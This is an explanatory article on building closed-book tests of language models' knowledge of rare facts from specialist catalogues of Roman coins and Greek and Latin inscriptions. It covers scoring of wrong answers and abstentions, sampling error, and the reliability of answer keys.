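# Using small scholarly fields to test what language models know about rare facts

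## Rare facts, and who can check a model's answers about them

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then produces text, including answers to factual questions. Its answers about well-known things are mostly right. It errs more often on obscure matters, and its wrong answers tend to read just like its right ones. Measuring how often it errs on obscure facts requires questions whose answers somebody already knows, and few people know them. Many of those people work in small scholarly fields such as numismatics (the study of coins), epigraphy (the study of inscriptions) and taxonomy (the naming and classification of living things). Over generations, these specialists have compiled large catalogues of facts that hardly anyone else writes about.

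Another example comes from epistemology, the specialised branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge. In a well-known thought experiment, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts, and philosophers argue over whether the driver knows that it is a barn. Alvin Goldman made the case famous in a 1976 paper, but the idea was Carl Ginet's. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of factual knowledge, uses the question of who came up with the idea to show how replies should be marked, with Ginet as the correct answer. If a model answered "Alvin Goldman", most readers could not tell that it was wrong, and a quick search would repeatedly turn up Goldman's name beside the barns. Catching the error takes someone who knows the literature, or a record that such a person has compiled.

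Ginet's authorship belongs to the *long tail*, the many facts that each appear rarely in the text a model learns from. Researchers test how much of the long tail a model has learned with a *closed-book test*, in which it answers without search or documents. They mark its replies against an *answer key*, the set of answers they take to be correct. The model may also reply "I don't know", which is called an *abstention*. If researchers ask the model to state its confidence, they can also check its *calibration*, how closely that confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

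An answer key can come from a record that specialists made long ago, which a program can read at almost no cost, or from a specialist's new judgement. A record is enough if the question is only who proposed the fake-barn example. But if the model replies "Goldman, building on a suggestion of Ginet's", someone has to decide whether to count that as correct.

### Why models are weaker on rarely mentioned facts

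*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large-scale measurement of the link between how rare a fact is and how often language models get it wrong. The researchers took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and identified the main name in each question and in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then used software to record which names each document mentions in 2.1 terabytes of training text. The number of documents containing both names was their measure of how often the fact appeared in training. They mainly tested models whose training text is public, including BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). BLOOM answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents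 contained both names, and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

The count is rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest only mentioned both names.

Confusing questions don't explain why models do worse on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators on Natural Questions were most accurate on the rarest facts. But the annotators had the source passage in front of them, so this doesn't show that people would remember the answers. A retraining experiment gives better evidence. The team trained a smaller model, then retrained it after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text in all). Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely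 changed on questions that had only a few, because the original model had already failed most of them. The experiment therefore shows that removing mentions removes knowledge, but most of its evidence comes from common facts.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on the rare questions. Their trend line gave a quintillion parameters, although the figure in the paper's introduction is a quadrillion. The forecast deserves little weight today because it extends a line from one family of 2022 models over many orders of magnitude. No current model comes close to that size, yet the best ones now answer most of the questions on a test meant to need an expert. The paper's more important result for test design is that a model's weakness on rare facts disappeared when the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. A test that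 allows search therefore largely measures how well the search works.

More recent evidence supports this. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, audited 700 sentences from models' answers and counted how often the subject and object of each sentence occur together in a large body of text. They found that 24% of the sentences were correct when the two never occurred together, compared with 81% when they did so at least twenty times. Part of that gap has nothing to do with memory, because a false sentence often joins two things that no writer had reason to mention together. Fan's team counted mentions of whatever the model had asserted, whereas Kandpal's team counted mentions of the true answer.

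*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on how models lose rare facts and finds causes at every stage of a model's construction and use. The main cause lies in the first stage of training, which repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next word better. A fact's expected effect on the model is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A fact found in one document per million has a thousandth of the effect of a fact found in one per thousand, and later adjustments can overwrite that small effect. The model can also predict well by learning what is typical. If asked about a particular person born in eighteenth-century France, it may answer "peasant". This helps explain why errors about rare things sound so plausible.

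Rare facts can also be lost at later stages. Models read text in fragments, and an unusual name is split into more fragments than a common word. Training on human ratings can teach a model to hedge about anything obscure. When the model writes its answer, the usual settings discard improbable words, which may include the correct rare name.

Badhe and colleagues add that what belongs to the long tail depends on more than frequency. Knowledge can be rare because of its language, culture, specialism or date, and these overlap. A Greek inscription from a minor city is rare on nearly every count. The survey summarizes other people's experiments and reports none of its own. Some of the causes of failure it lists lead to a confident wrong answer, and others to an "I don't know" from a model that did in some sense have the fact. A test that records only whether the answer was right cannot distinguish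 between these two failures.

### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

Most tests of factual knowledge have reported accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as no answer. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer loses a point, the expected gain from guessing becomes *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of half a point, the expected gain is positive when *q* is above one-third. The size of the penalty depends on a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is, which data cannot settle.

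Jackson and colleagues chose the full point. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, and the first version of their test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no tools or documents, and the instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second model then sorts each reply into one of four groups: correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or abstained (*a*). From these come the net score, which the firm calls the Omniscience Index, and the *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

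net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Three imaginary models, each with 100 questions, show how the figures behave.

| Model | Correct | Partial | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 12 | 45 | 40% | 20% | 28 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 80% | 82 |

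Model A answers more questions correctly than model B, but it also gives wrong answers more than three times as often. Models A and C have the same hallucination rate, although A gives forty wrong answers and C gives only eight. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the knowledge to give a right one, and is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are false. It also covers a different set of questions for each model, because each fails on different ones.

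When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy. On the harder set that remained, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a top accuracy of 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and a top net score of 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

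More knowledgeable models are not consistently more willing to abstain. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures do not strictly measure calibration, because models taking the test do not state how confident they are.

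### Who writes the questions

All of these scores depend on the answer key being right and the questions being a fair selection. In AA-Omniscience, a program built on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards those that are ambiguous or too easy, and people only review the result. For example, many cases would have fitted the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the program changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit OpenAI's own models.

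Earlier tests relied on human annotators. Contractors wrote the questions for SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short questions with a single correct answer, and specialists competing for prizes wrote those for Humanity's Last Exam. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, describes two tests that use other sources. LPFQA takes its questions from professional forums, where engineers, doctors or programmers have asked about problems at work. According to *Encyclo-K* (2025), the test of that name randomly combines single statements from textbooks into new questions for each run, which makes the questions hard to memorise in advance. Models scored over 20 percentage points lower on these combined questions than on ordinary ones about a single concept.

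Bytedance Seed built the two tests partly because it was dissatisfied with SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, whose rare facts it considers only occasionally useful at work. That criticism is fair with respect to what most users need, and it would apply even more to facts about ancient coins. But for someone studying how models behave when they know little about a subject, a fact's usefulness matters less than its rarity and the certainty of its answer. A model that abstains sensibly about coins may not do the same about drug doses.

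Choosing what to test is the harder problem. Jackson and colleagues picked fields of economic weight, which together account for 44% of American wages, and nobody choosing on that basis would pick Greek epigraphy. More generally, a fixed set of questions covers only what its writers thought to ask, so a model may look excellent on those questions while large areas of weak knowledge go unmeasured. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) starts from this objection. In this project, by Saeed and Razniewski, a model writes a whole encyclopedia from memory so that checkers can audit a sample of it. The statistical remedy is to draw questions at random from a *sampling frame*, a complete list of items, but nobody has such a list for human knowledge as a whole.

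### What small fields offer, and three doubts

Specialists in some small fields maintain *curated databases* of their own subject, which are structured collections of facts that they correct as they find errors. A catalogue of coin types can list every type known to its compilers, including unremarkable ones that no question-writer would think of, and give the ruler, mint and date for each. A researcher can draw five hundred entries at random and have both the questions and the answer key without consulting anyone. Agreed reference numbers also make answers easier to mark. Two numismatists who cite the same catalogue number mean the same type, however differently they describe it, so a marker can check the number without having to interpret a description.

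Specialists can also check a model's answers, and they immediately notice errors that outsiders miss. For example, a model may name the right emperor for a coin but the wrong mint, or restore a damaged inscription with a formula that came into use a century after it was carved. They can tell when the database, not the model, is wrong.

The first doubt is whether enough experts are available to check the answers. Few people can do this, and they have other work, so a test that needs them to judge every reply soon runs out of people to ask. Taking the correct answers from a database avoids most of this work, but it limits the test to questions the database can answer.

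Specialists also disagree, especially about dates and attributions, and a database usually gives one answer even where specialists hold several. The *expert disagreement rate* is the share of test questions on which qualified reviewers reject the answer key. If it is 10%, a model that always agreed with the reviewers would be marked wrong on a tenth of the questions.

The last doubt is *leakage*, any route by which a test's questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. Many of these databases are free to read online, which makes them convenient for testing but also lets any company that gathers web pages for training collect them. Test makers commonly keep a *held-out set*, questions that stay private so that nobody can train a model on them. But if those questions are drawn from a public catalogue, their answers are still available to train on.

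## Ancient coins: sampling questions from a type catalogue

Numismatists organise ancient coins by *type*. Two coins belong to the same type if their designs have the same content on both sides. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (Reid and Arandjelović, 2026) gives this definition under the name "issue". Small differences in how an engraver drew a figure or spaced the letters don't count. The front of the coin is its *obverse*, which on Roman coins usually has a ruler's portrait, and the back is its *reverse*. The writing on either side is the *legend*.

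### What the catalogues record

*Roman Imperial Coinage* (RIC) is the standard catalogue of coins issued by the Roman emperors. Its ten volumes appeared between 1923 and 1994 and cover the period from 31 BC to AD 491, according to the American Numismatic Society's *Roman Imperial Coinage and OCRE*. Each entry gives the ruler, mint, date, legends and designs of one type, and a reference number that dealers and museums cite. The Society and New York University put the catalogue online as Online Coins of the Roman Empire (OCRE), which has over 43,000 types and an open licence.

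Hundreds of cities in the empire also struck their own coins, mostly in bronze. *Roman Provincial Coinage* (RPC) covers these. RPC Online's *What is Roman provincial coinage?* defines provincial coins as those not in RIC and OCRE, so a researcher can draw questions from both RPC and OCRE without asking about the same type twice. *EpiDoc-based and AI-aided edition of coins* (Spoerri Butcher, Sheppard and Mairat 2025) reports that RPC contains more than 70,000 types from about 700 cities, dating from 40 BC to AD 297/8.

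A separate project, Nomisma.org, gives each mint, ruler and denomination a permanent identifier that databases can share. A program can use these identifiers to tell Caesarea in Cappadocia from Caesarea Maritima in Judaea, which matters when it has to mark an answer that says only "Caesarea".

### How a random sample measures a field

A researcher can use RPC as a sampling frame by drawing 300 entries at random and asking the model the same kind of question about each. Because every type has an equal chance of selection, the share the model answers correctly estimates the share it would answer correctly across the whole catalogue.

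The estimate will be off by some amount because of the luck of the draw. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the usual size of that error is

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For 300 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25 / 300), or about 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. If the researcher repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the estimates would fall within that distance of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

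Correcting for the catalogue's finite size of 70,000 types shrinks the margin of error by only about 0.2%. The formula fails when a model gets nothing right, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case the 95% upper limit for *n* questions is roughly 3/*n*, so a model that gets all 300 questions wrong could probably answer less than 1% of the questions drawn from the whole catalogue.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than giving each its own sample. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the first model answers correctly and *c* the share that only the second does. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

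√( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

Suppose two models answer the same 300 questions, and only the first is right on 45 of them and only the second on 15. The first leads by 10 points, with a margin of plus or minus 4.9 points. If the models had scored 55% and 45% on separate samples of 300 questions, the margin would have been 8.0 points, and the same lead would be much less certain.

All this assumes that the researcher draws types directly from the full list. Drawing 30 cities and then ten types from each would keep cities with a large coinage from dominating, but it would make the estimate less precise. A model that answers correctly about one of a city's coins is more likely to answer correctly about its others, so ten questions about the same city provide less information than ten about different cities. The variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the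 number of questions per city and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same city. If *r* is 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the margin of error rises from 5.7 points to about 9.5.

The sampling frame is itself incomplete. According to RPC Online's *Introduction*, the editors work through the coinage in chronological slices and keep adding new finds. *Roman Provincial Coinage Online* (Howgego, Mairat and Heuchert) reports that in April 2020 the database held about 58,500 types, based on 279,000 coins. A test drawn then could not have included any of the more than 11,000 types added since. If those come mainly from particular periods or regions, the old sample would give a misleading estimate of the model's knowledge of the field as it now stands.

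Editors also decide what counts as one entry. The original RIC volume on the emperor Hadrian put coins with slightly different busts under a single number, as 101a, 101b and 101c. The revised volume of 2019 gives each variation its own number. A random draw of numbers would therefore give that group one chance of selection under the old edition and three under the new one. The American Numismatic Society has had to renumber its 1,600 coins of Hadrian, and an answer key that used the old numbers would need updating too. The practical remedy is to save a dated copy of the catalogue and use it for both the sample and the key.

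### Turning two entries into questions

Entries still need work after they are drawn. For example, RPC Online's *RPC X, — (unassigned; ID 60271)* describes a bronze coin of Anazarbus, a city in what is now southern Turkey. The dash means the type still has no number in volume X, so a test would have to identify it by its database ID.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| City and province | Anazarbus, Cilicia |
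| Reign | Valerian and Gallienus |
| Person on the obverse | Valerian |
| Year on the coin | ΒΟϹ = 272 |
| Date | AD 253/4 |
| Reverse legend | ΜΗΤΡΟΠ, Γ Γ, ΕΤ ΒΟϹ, ΑΝΑΖΑΡΒΟΥ |
| Reverse design | Six prize crowns in two rows, with a palm branch in the centre top one |
| Earlier catalogue | Ziegler 835 |
| Recorded specimens | 11 |

The simplest method is to hide one field of a catalogue entry and ask for it. Hiding the portrait gives the question "Which emperor appears on the coin that Anazarbus dated year 272?", and the expected answer is "Valerian". But Valerian ruled jointly with his son Gallienus, and Numista's *Æ23*, a page in an online catalogue for collectors, describes a coin of the same city and year with Gallienus on it. A model that answered "Gallienus" would be marked wrong even though its answer is correct for a real coin.

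Hiding the city causes a different problem. The last word of the reverse legend means "of Anazarbus", so any question that quotes the whole legend contains the answer.

The date looks safer to ask about. Greek cities wrote numbers with letters, and here Β is 2, Ο is 70 and Ϲ, a form of sigma, is 200. Anazarbus counted its years from 19 BC, so year 272 began in AD 253. "Which year AD corresponds to year 272 of the era of Anazarbus?" has one accepted answer, AD 253/4, although the test's makers must decide in advance whether to accept "253". But the question has little to do with this particular coin, because a model can answer it by subtraction if it has learned when the era began. RPC Online also lists another Valerian type with the same year, so sampling both types would test the same fact twice.

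The design singles out the type better. A question could describe a bronze coin of Anazarbus from year 272, with a laureate bust of Valerian on the front and six prize crowns on the back, and ask what the centre top crown contains. Before the question is used, a program should find every catalogue entry that fits the description and confirm that each has a palm branch there. A model might still guess correctly, since the palm was a common emblem of victory. One check is to ask again without the city, year and emperor. If the model still answers "a palm branch", its success on the full question is weak evidence that it knows this coin.

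Some details of the coin have no safe answer. The letter Γ, which stands for 3, appears twice. In the entry, the first Γ refers to three eparchies, or provinces, and the second to the city's third neocorate, a title linked to temples of the imperial cult. Spoerri Butcher and colleagues show an edition of a similar coin from the same city and year that reverses these two meanings.

The second example is a coin type from Caesarea in Cappadocia, under the emperor Gordian III. Its reverse legend describes the city as a metropolis, ΕΝΤΙΧ and twice neocorate, and ends with "year 4". RPC Online's *RPC VII.2, 3335* prints the difficult word as ΕΝΤΙ(Χ)(Ι)(ΟΝ), because some coins of the type have more of its letters than others. In their slides, Spoerri Butcher and colleagues expand it as both *entichiōn* and *entichiou*, connect it with the adjective *enteichios*, and translate it as "walled" or "walled-off".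 A question about the full Greek word therefore has at least two defensible answers. The only answer to a question about what we learn about Caesarea from the title is that it had walls, but someone with good Greek could work that out from the word for "wall" without knowing the coin.

The legend does not identify a single type either. Numista's *Æ25* lists a coin from the same city and year that also bears ΕΝΤΙΧ but has Gordian's wife Tranquillina on the front.

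RPC's notation lets a program find doubtful entries. As RPC Online's *Core Collection* explains, a question mark in an edited text means low certainty, a dash in round brackets means that nobody knows how to complete an abbreviation, and square brackets enclose letters that the editors have restored because every surviving coin is too worn to read. It would be more informative to keep the entries with these marks and report their results separately than to drop them. Dropping them would make the answer key more reliable, but models probably do worst on worn and puzzling coins, so the remaining sample would overstate a model's accuracy.

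### The language model behind part of the catalogue

A language model wrote the first drafts of many of RPC's expanded texts and translations. Between June 2024 and June 2025, a team led by Jerome Mairat at Oxford set out to edit and translate all the catalogue's inscriptions. Spoerri Butcher and colleagues count more than 150,000 inscriptions, about 50,000 of them distinct, and conclude that nobody could do the work by hand. They rejected GPT-3.5 as too weak and chose GPT-4, partly for its knowledge of Greek, Latin and ancient cities.

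The team's software sends the model each inscription with information about the coin, instructions and a worked example. The model writes out the abbreviations, then translates the text into English. For example, it expands IMP M IVL PHILIPPVS P F AVG to "Imperator Marcus Iulius Philippus Pius Felix Augustus". An ordinary program then compares this expansion with the letters on the coin and puts the added letters in brackets, producing "Imp(erator) M(arcus) Iul(ius)" and so on.

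The team later fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on 2,000 examples of the task. Spoerri Butcher and colleagues report that it became quicker, more accurate and more consistent, and that its drafts needed less revision, but they give no error rate. They list costs of $0.011 for GPT-4o and $0.005 for the smaller GPT-4o mini without saying what each amount covers. If these are prices per inscription, all 50,000 different texts would cost about $550 with GPT-4o or $250 with GPT-4o mini. RPC Online's *A New Initiative to Edit and Translate All RPC Coin Inscriptions* gives a different account, in which the team used GPT-4 for the first few thousand inscriptions and then GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples.

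The slides also include a list of texts that needed correction. One coin misspells Aurelius as ΑΥΡΗΛΙΣ, without the omicron, but the edited text puts the final sigma in brackets, as if that were the missing letter. In another text, the mark that should follow a Greek numeral is inside the word for "year". Such mistakes may come from the bracketing program as easily as from the model. The team concludes that AI speeds up the work but "requires critical oversight". Judging by the project's statistics, that oversight took a lot of work. They list 23,686 different inscriptions under Mairat's name, 12,787 under Joe Sheppard's and 1,045 under Jonathan Setzer's.

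The model was given the coin's legend and details, so none of this was a closed-book test, but it does affect which RPC fields a test can safely use. A question whose answer comes from the expanded text or the translation may favour models that make the same choices as GPT-4o, much as AA-Omniscience's questions may favour the OpenAI model that wrote them. The city, ruler and date fields don't have this risk, because they don't depend on GPT-4o's drafts.

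### Disputed dates

The fields that specialists fill in can still be controversial. The best-known coins of ancient Athens are silver pieces with Athena on one side and an owl on the other, and numismatists have disagreed about when they were first made. *Fact-Checking AI* (Nebel, 2024), a column in the collectors' magazine *The Numismatist*, summarises the dispute. In 1924 Charles Seltman dated the first owls to 561–556 BC, during the tyranny of Pisistratus. In 1976 Colin Kraay moved the date to 525–500 BC, and Ross Holloway supported the later date in 1999.

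Archaeology helped settle a similar question about the island of Aegina, whose early silver coins show a sea turtle. In 1933 excavators at Persepolis found one in a stone box that the Persians had buried in 511 BC. Kraay reasoned that Aegina's coinage must have started well before then to have become important enough for such a burial. He put its beginning in the third quarter of the sixth century BC, and Ian Carradice and Martin Price later gave the same range, 550–525 BC.

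A type catalogue usually gives the outcome of such a debate and cites other publications for the arguments. The entry for the Anazarbus coin has one line for the date and another for references to earlier publications. When opinion shifts, the editors replace the date, as they did for many of Hadrian's coins in the 2019 revision of RIC. A model that knows the newer date would then be marked wrong if the answer key came from the older edition, while a key from the newer edition would count the older date as an error even though most of the model's training text may still give it.

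A catalogue can also store disagreement as data. Corpus Nummorum, a database of ancient Greek coins run from Berlin, has shared its work with the Imagines Nummorum project, for which Jan Köster built a prototype called the "Curator" in March 2026. The Curator stores research data in a graph, a database of items and the links between them, which a language model consults before it answers. According to Corpus Nummorum, the data include "all its uncertainties and diverging opinions", so the model can report real disagreements instead of imitating scholarly doubt. Köster used a small, cheap Gemini model because, he reasoned, the answers depend mostly on the graph.

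The announcement contains no accuracy figures, and the Curator could not serve as a closed-book test because its purpose is to supply the facts. Its data could still improve such a test. If the answer key for the first Athenian owls listed both Seltman's and Kraay's dates, with attributions, a marker could recognise 560 BC as an older scholarly view rather than an invention.

### Tests of models on coins

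As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a closed-book test of numismatic knowledge with questions drawn from a catalogue. The existing tests are a few informal trials by numismatists and some larger ones that use photographs.

Nebel first asked ChatGPT for the earliest coin depicting Athena. Its answer was tetradrachms (four-drachma coins) of Aegina from around 600 BC, which never existed. Aegina's largest early coin was a different denomination, a stater, and had a turtle on it. When asked about tetradrachms of Naxos in Sicily, ChatGPT described lions' heads and bunches of grapes, but the real reverse always shows the woodland spirit Silenus. An AI answer from Google didn't include the false Athena coin, but it also dated Aegina's coinage to around 600 BC. It also described the earliest coins as electrum, a mixture of gold and silver, when they were all silver.

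Most of these are plain errors, but Nebel's marking of the Athenian date is debatable. ChatGPT gave 550–500 BC as the period when the city's better-known tetradrachms emerged. Nebel counted this as wrong because the owls began in about 527–510 BC, the reign of the tyrant Hippias. ChatGPT's range is vague, but it contains all of that period and all of Kraay's. Test designers have to decide before a test begins whether a vague answer should lose a mark.

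A trial on much more familiar coins also went badly. In *How AI Is Transforming Numismatics*, an article for the website CoinsWeekly, Wieschowski asked ChatGPT to list Germany's commemorative two-euro coins, apart from a series on the federal states. Nine of the sixteen coins it listed were correct and five were invented, including one for the painter Albrecht Dürer. When Wieschowski repeated the question, the list changed and included a coin for the fiftieth anniversary of the Red Army Faction, a terrorist group.

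Both trials used old versions of ChatGPT and topics the writers picked themselves, so the standard error formula doesn't apply. A handful of questions can't establish Nebel's conclusion that such errors are probably universal. The trials are better evidence of the kinds of mistake that occur. ChatGPT's false answers were generally things that a Greek city or the German mint could plausibly have put on a coin, as one would expect from a model that falls back on typical answers.

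Vardera, a company that sells software for identifying and pricing collectibles, ran the largest comparison of recent models. Parfitt (2026), its chief AI officer, reports the results in *Vardera's AI Coin Identification and Grading*. The company tested its own model and six general-purpose ones on photographs of 1,188 American and world coins from 191 years of minting. Its model misidentified 1.5% of them, compared with 8.1% for the best of the others, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On grading, which means judging a coin's condition on a standard scale, Vardera's model had an error rate of 4%, and the next best, Claude Fable 5, had 38%.

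With more than a thousand coins, these gaps are too large to be chance. The comparison's weakness is that Vardera chose the coins and the rules, and trained its model specifically for the task. The coins are also modern, and many presumably have their date written on them, so the test mostly measures how well a model reads images. Still, a general-purpose model with an error rate of 8.1% can identify most such coins from a picture.

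Ancient coins are harder. *From Classification to Generation* (Lourenco and Arandjelović, 2026) used about 30,000 auction records of Roman imperial coins to train and test models that describe a coin from its photograph. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the right person in the portrait on 38% of the test coins. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 3% before further training on the auction records and 68% after it. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

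The results for legends help to separate reading from memory. Lourenco and Arandjelović measured the share of letters that had to be changed to correct each transcription. For obverse legends, it was 33% for GPT-4.1 and 19% for the retrained Qwen. On legends absent from Qwen's training data, the figures were 49% for GPT-4.1 and 45% for Qwen, so much of Qwen's advantage came from familiarity with common legends. In early experiments, they noticed the model writing a legend that suited the emperor in the portrait but contradicted letters clearly visible on the coin, so they blurred the middle of some training images to make the model use the rim.

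The answer key was unreliable. Auction houses had written the descriptions for buyers, often leaving out visible details, and GPT-4.1 mini had sorted the text into fields. For roughly one coin in seven, the researchers' software could not find the portrayed person's name in the description, so they took the name from an image classifier that was right 79% of the time in testing. A model that correctly recognised the emperor on one of those coins could be marked wrong because the classifier had misidentified him. Lourenco and Arandjelović acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with imperfect labels, and call for a set of coins that experts have described in a consistent format.

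## Greek and Latin inscriptions: hidden letters, dates and places

Most inscriptions on stone exist in a single copy, so when a corner breaks off, its words are lost, whereas a legend that has worn off one coin often survives on another of the same type. Epigraphers try to work out the missing words. They also try to establish when and where the text was carved, because many stones have moved far from where they first stood and radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone. For all three tasks they rely heavily on *parallels*, other inscriptions with similar wording or names.

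Restoration is also an easy way to test a model. A researcher can hide letters that are still on the stone, ask the model to supply them, and check its answers against the originals.

### The databases and their brackets

The Packard Humanities Institute (PHI) runs the main online collection of Greek inscriptions. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 178,551 transcribed texts, which PHI assigns to 84 regions of the ancient world. The dates come in several languages and many formats, from exact years to "late 7th/6th". The team's software extracted a clear range of years for 60% of the inscriptions. The rest have no date or one that a program can't interpret. Any test that asks for dates therefore leaves out a large part of the collection, probably including many of the inscriptions that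 specialists know least about.

The two most important databases for Latin are the Epigraphik-Datenbank Clauss/Slaby (EDCS) and the Epigraphic Database Heidelberg (EDH), which is smaller but more consistently structured. *Usage of Language Model for the Filling of Lacunae* (Brunello, Colombi and colleagues, 2023) reports over 537,000 inscriptions in EDCS, but only 211,601 after removing empty and repeated entries, so an entry drawn at random from the full list would often make an unusable question. For the province of Africa Proconsularis, centred on modern Tunisia, Ogawa's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automatic Generation of EpiDoc TEI* counts 33,448 inscriptions in EDCS and 4,440 in EDH. A random sample from EDH would therefore test a model's knowledge of a selection that may not represent the larger body of inscriptions.

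Both databases broadly follow the Leiden conventions, the epigraphers' rules for showing the state of a text. As in the coin catalogue RPC, square brackets enclose letters an editor has restored, and round brackets enclose letters that complete an abbreviation. Dashes mark a gap that nobody has filled, and a dot under a letter marks a doubtful reading. EDCS also has some signs of its own. The notation `ser<v=B>us` means the stone has a B where standard Latin has a v, and a 3 in square brackets marks a gap of unknown length.

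A program has to remove these signs before a model can use the text. If it removes the square brackets but keeps what is inside them, an editor's proposals look the same as letters on the stone.

### Hiding letters that survive

In the standard test, a program replaces between one and ten surviving letters with dashes, and the model suggests what the letters were. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of gaps for which the model's first suggestion is exactly right. *Top-20 accuracy* is the share for which the right letters are among its twenty best suggestions, the kind of list an epigrapher would want to look through. The *character error rate*, as in the tests on coin legends, is the share of letters that need correcting in the first suggestion. If the hidden letters are *cundus* and the model suggests *cellus*, three of the six letters are wrong, so the error rate is 50%.

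Assael and colleagues calculated each score separately for the ten gap lengths and then averaged the results. Otherwise a model could do well mainly by filling one-letter gaps.

In the same test, the model usually has to predict a region and a date as well. It assigns a probability to each decade, and the researchers compare the average of that distribution with the range of years historians give. If the range is 300–250 BC, an average of 273 BC counts as no error and an average of 240 BC as an error of ten years. This measure is lenient when the range is wide, since any average within a three-century range counts as no error. Unlike the score for hidden letters, it also depends on scholars' conclusions.

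### Why restored letters make a poor answer key

A damaged stone from Uthina, a Roman colony in Africa Proconsularis, shows the problem. Ogawa compares its text in the two Latin databases.

| Line | EDH | EDCS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [--- Iun]oni [---] | ]ON[3] |
| 2 | [--- Se?]cundus [---] | [3 Iu]cundus [3] |
| 3 | [--- pisci?]nas incru[statas? ---] | [3 pisci]nas incru[statas(?) 3] |
| 4 | [---]ium promi[serat ---] | [3]IV promi[serat |

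The text seems to concern someone's promise and some pools with a facing, perhaps of marble. The letters *cundus* in line 2 are the end of a man's name. EDH has Secundus, with a question mark, and EDCS has Iucundus. Both are real Roman names, and no specialist could determine which is right because the first two letters no longer exist. If a test asked for those letters, "Se" would be right with a key from EDH and wrong with one from EDCS.

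A better question hides the *und* of *cundus*, which both databases record as surviving, so the answer is certain. But the remaining letters, *c---us*, could also be the end of Marcellus, and a model that suggested *ell*, a sensible restoration, would be marked wrong. Letters recorded as surviving also need checking, because the databases sometimes disagree. In line 1, EDH has *oni* outside the brackets and EDCS has only *ON*, and the two also differ in line 4. A program could compare the databases and avoid every letter on which they disagree, without a specialist's help.

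Historians call treating a proposed restoration as fact "history from square brackets". Assael and colleagues argue that their model avoids this because it only offers suggestions for scholars to consider. That is a fair defence of a research tool, but restorations are still not a sound answer key. Assael and colleagues used them as one when they tested their model on an Athenian decree with 378 missing letters and counted its 45 departures from a modern edition as mistakes. Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, test only on intact passages, because nobody can guarantee that a restoration matches the original wording.

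*Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter model trained to restore Greek texts and tested on real gaps. On inscriptions, its first suggestion matched the published restoration 48% of the time. When specialists compared differing versions without knowing which was which, they judged the model's at least as good in 36.5% of cases. If that share holds for all the disagreements, specialists would accept about 67% of the model's suggestions, and an answer key made of published restorations would understate its performance by almost 20 percentage points. The team was evaluating its own model, and the specialists could judge only whether a reading was plausible, but the gap is large enough to be a strong reason to avoid such a key.

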